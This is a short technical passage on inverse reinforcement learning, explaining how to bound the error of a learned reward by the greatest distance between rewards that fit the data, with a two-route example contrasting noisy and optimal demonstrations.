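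Both distances compare two reward functions, so measuring the error in a learned reward requires the true one. A researcher has the true reward when testing a learning method on a simulated task, but nobody has the true reward of a commuter or a doctor. Without it, the researcher can still calculate the greatest distance between any two rewards that fit the data, as Skalse and Abate do. If this distance is small and the choice model is right, whichever reward the algorithm returns will be close to the true one. In the two-route task, the greatest distance is 0 for noisy demonstrations with a known inverse temperature. For optimal demonstrations it is about 0.79, because an agent that always goes *long* and then finishes may barely prefer *long* to *short*, or may barely prefer *finish* to *quit*.
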